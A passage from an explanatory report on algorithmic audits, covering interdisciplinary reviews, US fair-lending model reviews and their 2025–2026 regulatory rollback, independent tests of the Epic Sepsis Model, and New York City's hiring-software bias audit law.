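This leaves staff with the hardest judgements. A programme manager told Rismani and colleagues that teams working without guidance ask "What's fair enough?" and "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" Staff cannot answer either question from a general standard, nor can they use a risk procedure to decide whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Failure analysis might make it slightly safer, but would not address the objection that this judgement should not be automated at all.

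### Reviewers from other disciplines

Raji and colleagues want people with different backgrounds to take part in reviews, and the hip-fracture audit shows why. A reviewer needs medical knowledge to recognise that a set of errors all involve patients with Paget's disease. A data scientist could calculate the overall error rate correctly without thinking to group patients by bone disease.

People from different fields also define problems differently and propose different solutions. A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. Engineers tended to suggest retraining a model or filtering its outputs, while ethicists, social scientists and designers preferred changes to the interface, company policy or user education. In the photo booth, an engineer might retrain the smile detector, while a designer might add a button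 for customers who do not want to smile.

Such cooperation takes time. The experts a project needs are seldom on the product team, so somebody has to find them and explain the system to them. Even a varied team may be too narrow. One AI ethicist worried that the group was "imposing an American lens" on products for people worldwide. Many ethicists and social scientists work outside product teams. This frees them from the pressure to launch, but they must persuade others to make the changes they recommend.

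In a more recent study, the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build, manage or regulate AI systems and compared their accounts with published documents. The interviewees said that technical corrections alone can't make a system fair, and they called for more diverse participation and stronger accountability. Many described weak enforcement of ethical standards at work. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the study did not measure whether diverse reviewers produce fairer systems.

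There is less evidence on involving the people an AI system affects. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed were keen to work with communities but could do so only when they had the resources. Deng and colleagues found that companies have begun to involve users and outside experts, often with friction. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that its audit method needs input from affected communities, gathered in non-technical discussions about who could be harmed. The method's designers wrote the article, so it is weak evidence that the method works.

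None of these studies compared what a mixed group and a purely technical team found when reviewing the same system. There are good reasons to expect the mixed group to notice more, but nobody can say how much more, or which specialists are worth the cost. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, reports that recommendations call for technical, clinical, regulatory and ethical skills, but no common guidance specifies which roles an audit team must include.

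### When checklists become paperwork

Raji and colleagues take seriously the common objection that people will fill in forms without thinking. Checklists have improved safety in aerospace, but someone who works through a list mechanically can miss how several small problems combine. They advise companies to avoid yes-or-no questions, ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, and base the questions on real failures.

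The wording of audit questions can make a big difference. An engineer can answer "Did you test for bias?" with a tick. It is harder to bluff when the engineer has to state which groups the team compared, how many people were in each, how large the biggest gap was and who decided that it was acceptable. An auditor can check those answers and repeat the test.

Auditors need to check even good answers. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents but left known security flaws unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017. An auditor who only read the policies might have missed the problem, but asking for proof that a particular known flaw had been repaired could have exposed it.

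Too much paperwork can also take time away from the work it is supposed to support. Raji and colleagues allow for a lighter version of their procedure where a full audit is unnecessary. A company could reasonably spend a few days auditing the photo booth and months auditing the child-abuse screening tool, but the team that built a product should not decide how thorough its audit will be.

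## Fairness reviews at US lenders

US federal law has banned discrimination in lending for about 50 years, and for most of that time lenders have used algorithms to decide who gets credit. Their fairness reviews are therefore probably the oldest of any industry that relies on algorithms. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) give the first account of these reviews from the people involved. They interviewed 35 people, counted here by main role: 11 engineers, 7 lawyers, 7 regulators and 10 people from vendors and other third parties.

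The reviews are internal. The lender appoints and pays the reviewers, and its executives decide what to do about the results. But government examiners inspect the lender's work, which gives the reviewers a source of leverage that fairness teams at technology companies lack.

The interviews did not cover smaller lenders or state regulators, and interviewees may have left out awkward details because their work is sensitive. The interviews also took place before the federal government finished rewriting the rules in 2026, so they describe a system that has since changed.

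### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers credit of every kind. For decades, regulators applied two doctrines under both laws. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means harming one group more than another through a rule that looks neutral. Such a rule is unlawful unless it meets a legitimate business need and no less harmful alternative could reasonably meet that need as well.

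Suppose a lender rejects everyone who has moved house in the past two years, and 70% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants pass this test. The impact ratio is 0.70 (49% divided by 70%), but the rule may still be lawful if people who have recently moved default more often. However, if checking past rent payments would predict defaults equally well and leave a smaller gap, the lender should use that check instead. Lenders therefore search for less discriminatory models.

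The two doctrines are hard to satisfy together. A lender has to know or estimate applicants' race to measure disparate impact, but to avoid disparate treatment it tries to keep that information from the people who build its models.

### Inspection without a complaint

Enforcement of US employment discrimination law depends almost entirely on complaints. Workers who suspect discrimination must go to a federal agency, which can sue the employer or let the workers sue. This works poorly for hiring algorithms, because a rejected applicant seldom knows how the system treated anyone else.

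Financial regulators have an additional power called supervision, which lets agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) routinely send examiners to a lender, even if nobody has complained. The examiners can tell the lender to correct a weakness, and the agency can start formal enforcement if the lender doesn't. Fair lending law applies to companies that provide credit, but not to those that only sell credit scores.

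All the participants who worked at lenders covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending unit, and almost all believed they had to test their models. They said examinations influenced their work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said, "we go through fair lending exams all the time," and explained that the firm searched for fairer models mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam. Another described using news of settlements with regulators to persuade colleagues to raise their standards. A participant who knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and expected none unless the law required it.

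These are opinions about what motivates companies, and the study did not compare similar lenders with and without examinations. The opinions are still fairly convincing, because the people who gave them had little reason to make their own employers sound reluctant.

Examinations can also limit what lenders test for. The law protects characteristics such as age, religion and national origin, but one engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex because that satisfied regulators.

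These reviews are not independent audits, even when regulators supervise them. The examiners are independent of the lender, but the lender's own staff choose the measures, run the tests and write the records that examiners see. The public can't read the results of an examination, whereas New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish a summary of their bias audits. Black and colleagues suggest that confidentiality helps lenders and regulators speak frankly, but they warn that it can also protect methods that suit the industry and don't work well.

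### The steps of a review

Practice varies, but most of the reviews participants described follow a similar order. Staff first rate the model's risk, which depends mainly on how directly the model affects customers. A model that approves credit cards or sets interest rates gets the most thorough review, while one that forecasts call-centre volume might get very little.

Reviewers then go through the model's variables, the pieces of information it uses. They remove protected characteristics and ask whether each remaining variable has a sensible connection to repaying a loan. They also calculate whether any variable correlates so closely with race or another protected characteristic that it acts as a proxy. A former regulator said lenders often keep lists of variables marked red if they are banned, yellow if they need more analysis, and green if they have a clear link to credit.

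Lenders next test the riskiest models for disparities between groups. They usually don't know applicants' race, because they seldom ask for it except on mortgage applications. Many estimate it from surnames and addresses using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which the CFPB described in a 2014 paper. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The surname gives even odds and the address multiplies them by four, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 80%. The estimate may be wrong for this applicant but still be useful for comparing large groups. Lenders have no similar method for most other characteristics, such as disability.

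With these estimates, reviewers can calculate several measures:

- The adverse impact ratio is lenders' version of the impact ratio and compares approval rates.
- The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the averages are 650 and 620 and the standard deviation is 60, the result is 0.5.
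- The marginal effect is the difference in the chance of approval that goes with belonging to a group, in percentage points.

Reviewers ask whether a gap between groups is too large to be due to chance and whether it is large enough to matter. One lender instead compared the model's predicted default rate for each group with that group's past default rate, and rated the model low-risk if it did not widen the past gap. A model could pass this test with a very low impact ratio, because the lender treated the past gap as sufficient justification.

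### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If the reviewers find a disparity that matters, many lenders look for another model that performs about as well but has a smaller disparity. In the most common method, called drop-one, engineers remove one variable, retrain the model, and check its performance and the disparity. They then put the variable back and remove the next one.

Drop-one, which removes one variable at a time, is simple and easy to explain to an examiner, but it misses a lot. If home ownership and time at an address are both correlated with race, removing either one leaves the other in the model. For a model with 40 variables, drop-one gives engineers 40 alternatives to try, out of more than a trillion possible sets of variables. One engineer called drop-one "an old school method" that no longer works. A former regulator said most companies don't try anything beyond it.

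A few lenders search much more widely. They build thousands of candidate models with different variables and training settings, discard any that perform worse than the original by more than a set limit, usually 1–2%, and choose the fairest of the rest. The invented results below show how much this limit matters. Performance here is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

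| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 0.72 |
| Candidate A | 0.797 | 0.73 |
| Candidate B | 0.793 | 0.78 |
| Candidate C | 0.786 | 0.83 |

A lender that accepts no loss of performance keeps the original. With a tolerance of 1%, the AUC can fall to 0.792, so the lender chooses candidate B. With a tolerance of 2%, it can fall to 0.784, and the lender chooses candidate C, the only one above the four-fifths mark.

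Even thousands of models are only a sample of the possible ones. One engineer's firm set a budget and searched as many models as the budget covered. It used demographic data only to measure models it had already trained, and its lawyers were satisfied that this kept race at "arm's length" from the design. Another engineer's firm had used generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, and found them far more effective than drop-one.

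The last step is to document the search. If a lender wants to launch a model despite a disparity, staff often write a memo for regulators that describes the model, its variables, its performance and the test results. The memo also lists any fairer alternatives staff found and explains why the lender did or did not adopt them.

### Who decides what fairness may cost

Reviewers can recommend a fairer model, but business executives can overrule them. An engineer described the fair lending team as a legal adviser and said an executive may reject its advice if the fairer model costs too much, as long as the business accepts the legal risk. A lawyer at another lender did not think the law required a bank to make unprofitable decisions.

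Executives and business staff also have the final say on how much performance the lender can give up, and several participants described constant arguments over this. One had worked with modellers who objected to a change of 0.000001 in the AUC. Another described modellers who used KS, the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers who fall below it. If 70% of defaulters but 20% of good borrowers score below 600, and no other score gives a larger gap, the KS is 0.5. These modellers would reject an alternative model with a KS of 0.49 if the original's was 0.5.

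The same participant thought this was inconsistent. Lenders often let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. If they accept a loss of that size to avoid retraining, it is hard to see why they would reject a smaller loss that would reduce discrimination. Even a small loss can cost a lender money across millions of loans, but that would also be a reason to retrain sooner.

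Reviewers who lacked the authority to require a change sometimes appealed to conscience. One lawyer would ask colleagues, "Would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?"

Regulators never set a tolerance or told lenders exactly how to test, so standards differ widely. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator had never seen two institutions test in quite the same way. Some lenders tolerated no loss of performance. One lender often skipped statistical testing for models that used ordinary credit data, because its staff were confident they could defend such models as normal industry practice. A lender like this has a fair lending unit and written procedures but may never find out how large its disparities are.

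Several participants wanted regulators to set a number, which would settle many of the arguments. The CFPB's paper on estimating race had a similar effect because it gave hesitant lenders a method they expected examiners to accept. But some lenders used the lack of rules to try better search methods, which an official list of approved techniques might have excluded. A regulator could set a minimum tolerance and leave the choice of search method open, although lenders would still have to agree on how to measure performance.

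Even with more precise rules, lenders would still have to consider many groups at once, and a change that helps one can hurt another. One engineer also described a "large gap" between a search meant to satisfy a regulator and one meant to find a better model, and a lender can thoroughly document even a weak search.

### The wall between builders and reviewers

Many lenders strictly separate the modellers, in the first line, from the fair lending reviewers, in the second. Only the reviewers can use demographic data. This is meant to prevent disparate treatment, because modellers who never see applicants' race can't easily put it into a model.

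At some lenders the builders may not see the test results either. An engineer said that after a bad result the builders "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong. They might remove a variable that had nothing to do with the disparity and send the model back, only for it to fail again. Reviewers also need a long time to understand a complex model that someone else built. One participant said the arrangement required "two complete new model teams". An engineer who wanted to address fairness during development left the company partly because the second line was reluctant to talk to the builders.

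This separation protects the reviewers' independence but makes it hard for builders to correct a problem early. The separation was more practical when models were small and engineers could easily produce a new version.

Some lenders are trying compromises. In one arrangement, the first line builds the best model it can, then has someone on its own staff test it for disparate impact as a separate task. Another lender gives modellers an automatic bias estimator, which provides some information about a model's disparities without revealing anyone's race or ethnicity. The lender limits how many times they can use it, because with enough attempts they could change one variable at a time, compare the results and work out which variables stand in for race. The lawyer who described the tool said that someone who ran it 150 times could get at the demographic information indirectly.

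The limit is a reasonable compromise, but it restricts honest attempts to improve a model. Black and colleagues doubt that the law requires so much caution, and they disagree with the common industry view that any use of protected characteristics during development is disparate treatment. Lenders have been slow to test that view without clear approval from a regulator.

### Independent validation of bank models

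Bank regulators have also long expected banks to check whether their models are accurate. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), centres on "effective challenge", which means that informed, objective people criticise a model and can get it changed. These people need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. By this standard, a fair lending team that executives can overrule may have too little influence even if its analysis is excellent.

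The regulators called this check validation. A model's builders could do some of the work, but an independent party had to review it critically. Banks also had to keep a list of their models and document them well enough for an outsider to understand how they worked.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of effective challenge but gives banks more freedom in how they organise it.

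| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates a model | Generally staff who did not build it, do not use it and have no stake in the result | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises it |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Which banks | All that the regulators supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
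| Generative and agentic AI | No specific exclusion | Excluded |

The regulators still want reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective. But they say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank can now more easily merge the teams that build and check its models. This could help if the old separation kept useful information from the builders, but it could also leave nobody willing to challenge the builders.

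Because generative and agentic AI are excluded, banks decide for themselves how to check their newest systems. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of the same date, that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. It also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

Both versions focus on harm to the bank, such as financial losses from a faulty model. Neither sets a fairness standard, so a model can pass validation despite large disparities between groups.

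### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has removed much of the pressure on lenders to conduct these reviews. In a 2025 memo, the CFPB said it would no longer assess bias "based solely on statistical evidence". Since statistics are the usual way to detect disparate impact, Black and colleagues say this essentially ended the CFPB's review of it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. By spring 2026, the CFPB had told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable.

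On 22 April 2026 the CFPB went further and changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the new rule, in force since 21 July, the Act does not cover disparate impact. The agency argues that the old rule went beyond the words of the statute. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB had never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

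The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate impact, and that regulators under both parties read the Act as covering disparate impact for 50 years. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently agreed. The CFPB can change its own regulation and enforcement, but the courts will decide what the Act means.

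The effect depends on the type of loan. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the biggest changes in credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows them. However, the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation. Some state laws also recognise disparate impact.

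Lenders everywhere still have a legal reason to review variables for proxies, because the new rule continues to ban proxies that a lender designs or uses to disadvantage a protected group. For a credit card model, however, the CFPB no longer gives lenders a reason to measure disparities or search for a fairer alternative. One lawyer had said in the interviews that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", but the interviews ended too early to show whether lenders have cut back.

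Examiners persuaded lenders to do work that they had not done in response to lawsuits alone. One weakness of relying on examiners' discretion was that a new administration could end much of the pressure with a memo, before it changed any regulation. Lenders that had built their reviews around what examiners wanted to see then had less reason to continue them.

Opponents are fighting the changes in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the CFPB's rule. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which helps represent the plaintiffs. In a separate dispute, a federal judge ruled in September that the administration's 2025 attempt to halt the CFPB's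 funding was unlawful (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

Some states are trying to fill the gap. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). But the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group for lenders, has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

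## Sepsis prediction in hospitals, tested by outside researchers

Researchers at several hospitals have published tests of the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used AI systems in American medicine, whereas lenders keep their fairness reviews confidential. The model estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it.

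Epic Systems included the model in the electronic health record software it sells. By 2021, 170 of its customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, were using the model. The first version used each patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, medicines and procedures, according to *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019). It combined these into a score from 0 to 100, which it updated every 15 to 20 minutes.

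Each hospital sets a threshold, and a score that reaches it can trigger an alert for staff to check the patient. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, chose a threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

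### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the model, according to the trade news site Fierce Healthcare. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

The model's AUC, the ranking measure that lenders also use, was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing which patients had sepsis would give 0.5. At a threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. For every 1,000 hospital stays, that works out roughly as follows:

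| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. Doctors were already treating most of the 22 patients in the top left corner. Only about five had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert. Staff who get this many false alarms can also learn to ignore the true ones.

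These figures are for the first version of the model, tested on patients from 2018 and 2019. Epic has since released a second version, which performs considerably better.

### How the researchers got the data

Michigan Medicine held both the patients' records and the model's scores. The software had already calculated the scores during normal hospital operations, so researchers only had to retrieve them, according to *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, a University of Michigan article about the later study by Kamran and colleagues. The researchers needed approval from the hospital's ethics board, but they did not need Epic to share its code or training data or run anything for them.

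The researchers could test the model without seeing how it worked internally because each patient's later record showed whether the prediction was correct. Outsiders who study other kinds of AI systems seldom have both the outputs and the outcomes.

The researchers were independent of Epic, which had not hired them and could not stop them from publishing. They were less independent of the hospital, Michigan Medicine, which belongs to their university and had chosen the threshold. The study is therefore a stronger check on Epic than on the hospital.

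### Why the results differed from Epic's

One reason is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. The Michigan team instead looked for clinical signs, such as organ dysfunction, using criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

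A later study shows how much the definition of sepsis can matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and the surrounding region. They used the same scores and changed only the definition.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
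|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A developer could publish any of these three AUCs truthfully. A hospital comparing two products needs to know which definition each developer used.

The timing of the predictions matters even more. Epic dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. But the first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score, and the model could appear to predict what the doctor already suspected.

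Kamran and colleagues measured this effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020. They calculated the first version's results three times, each time counting only predictions made before an earlier cut-off.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
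| Only those before staff ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row looks excellent but includes predictions made too late to help. The result in the last row is no better than guessing, and it covers the period when a warning would be most useful. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the definition.

Part of the drop occurs because less information is available early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders as an input, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it depended partly on what doctors had already noticed.

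The third reason is that hospitals differ. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the first version of Epic's model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In very sick patients, sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems. Epic had developed the model on data from three health systems, not including Michigan Medicine.

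The first version could also do well in an outside test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both versions at four health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so in at least one system it slightly exceeded Epic's own figures. The Michigan result was sound for Michigan, but other hospitals could not assume they would get the same result.

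### Epic's reply

Epic said in 2021 that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It considered a threshold of 6 suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher threshold suitable for ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

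The argument about thresholds is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients and does not depend on where a hospital sets its alerts. The benefit to the 183 patients, the five per 1,000 stays mentioned above, is real. Whether it justifies alerts on 181 of every 1,000 stays depends on how much staff time each alert takes.

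Epic also rejected the complaint that the model was secret. Customers' administrators could see the full formula, and customers could read its accuracy figures on a company website. This access helped hospitals that had already bought the software, but patients and outside researchers could not see these documents. The Michigan researchers objected to relying on confidential performance reports that no independent expert had reviewed.

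### The second version

Epic released the second version in 2022, trained on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Each hospital now also adjusts the model using its own past patients. These changes address two of the main explanations for the poor results, although the studies don't establish whether outside criticism prompted them.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters between 2023 and 2025. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with Epic's reported 0.83 to 0.86, and it outperformed the first version at all four health systems. Dutta and colleagues' AUC of 0.89 was also slightly above Epic's range for the same definition. In these outside tests, the new version performed about as well as Epic had claimed, unlike the first version, which had performed worse than claimed.

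False alarms are still common. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. At Michigan, that setting would produce about 190 alerts per 1,000 stays and catch roughly 25 of the 41 sepsis cases. In the 2021 study, nearly the same number of alerts caught a much smaller share of cases, though the comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

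The 2026 figures also leave out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless staff have blood count results, so the researchers excluded people who met the definition of sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The new version seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop in AUC when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactic acid test, another early sign that they suspect sepsis.

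Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The outside researchers could publish a bad result, but they could not make anyone stop using the model.

### How typical the case is

The sepsis model is well known partly because the gap between Epic's figures and the outside results was so large. Outside tests of other Epic models have found smaller gaps. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined the results of several studies for each model. The first sepsis model had an overall AUC of 0.65. A model that predicts hospital readmission had an AUC of 0.70, compared with Epic's figure of 0.73. The sepsis case shows that a developer's figures can be badly misleading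 for a particular hospital, even when hundreds of hospitals rely on the product, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

Accuracy tests also don't show whether a model helps patients. In one study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the first version. Dutta and colleagues warn that this study identified patients by billing codes, and that staff looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if care did not improve. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotic treatment. A good AUC is a reason to try a model, but a hospital would still have to compare what happens to patients with and without the alerts.

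### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

Because results vary so much between hospitals, Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model locally. Many don't do this consistently. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

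Newer figures are somewhat better. The federal health technology office, ASTP (2025), asked hospitals that use predictive AI how many of their models they had evaluated.

| Hospitals that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

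The earlier figures of 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most" models, so they probably don't mean that the remaining hospitals tested nothing. The improvement came mainly from hospitals extending their existing testing to more models.

These answers are hard to verify. About half the hospitals responded to the 2024 survey, usually through one senior technology manager, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a full study to a quick look at a chart. Of those who responded, 15% didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had evaluated them for bias. But 66% said their hospital had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive AI, so at many hospitals the job no longer falls to technical staff alone.

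Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals are less likely to test the models they use. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high profit margins and those that build their own models test more. But a hospital that buys a model has more reason to test it, because it knows less about how the model works.

Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure precisely how many a model catches. Suppose a hospital has 40 cases a year and its model catches 24 of them, or 60%. The model's true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. To narrow that range, the hospital would have to collect several years of data, during which the model might change, or combine its results with those of similar hospitals. It can't assume that results from a large teaching hospital apply, because patients there are often sicker.

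Hospitals are also adopting systems that are harder to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with the patient's later record, but someone has to go back to the recording to find out what an AI-written note left out.

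## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Job applicants, unlike hospitals that use a sepsis model, have no records against which to check the software that assesses them. Outside checks therefore require either the cooperation of the companies that sell or use the software, or a law that compels them. In 2021 New York City passed such a law, Local Law 144, which requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools and publish the results. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

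### Two voluntary audits

Before the law took effect, two vendors of hiring software arranged outside audits. Researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, whose assessments predict how well candidates would do a job. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells assessments to employers. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares the two audits.

| | Pymetrics | HireVue |
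|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven models, some picked at random from recent clients | One assessment |
| Payment | A grant, paid before the results | A contract with HireVue |
| Access | Documents, data and source code | Documents, plus talks with staff and outsiders |
| Right to publish | The researchers kept it, except for proprietary material | HireVue put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement |
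| Finding | The process for building models met a legal standard for non-discrimination | The assessment met a legal standard for non-discrimination |

The Northeastern researchers did not tell pymetrics in advance what they would examine, so the company could not prepare for particular tests. They also ran the code on invented data to check how it handled them. However, they published no bias figures for the finished models, so readers learned that the company had a sound process but not how large the gaps between groups were in the tools employers were using.

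ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or test any of its models, and it acknowledged that the assessment it reviewed was not representative. The review also left out the types of model most likely to be biased. According to Brookings, HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release. Because of the nondisclosure agreement, few people could compare the press release with the report. Brookings makes no similar complaint about pymetrics, though its auditors examined seven models and could not vouch for every model the company sold either.

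Both vendors contracted and paid their auditors. Brookings points out that the academics had other sources of income and did the more thorough job, while the consultancy depended on clients. Two cases can't establish that the auditors' finances explain the difference in thoroughness, especially as the vendors granted such different access. But any vendor could copy the safeguards of paying in advance and guaranteeing the right to publish. No professional standard required these safeguards or prevented HireVue from calling a review of documents an audit.

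### What Local Law 144 requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It published two drafts of the detailed rules before adopting the final version in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), and it began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

An employer first decides whether the law covers its software. To be covered, the software must make predictions or sort people into groups, using a technique in which the computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights. The law also applies only if the employer bases its decision on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

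Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience. The law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 35% for the score, 45% for the interview and 20% for experience, the law no longer covers the tool, although the same software still affects who gets the job.

The law covers screening at any stage and final decisions on hiring and promotion, for jobs tied to an office in the city. It does not cover software that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because those people are not yet applicants.

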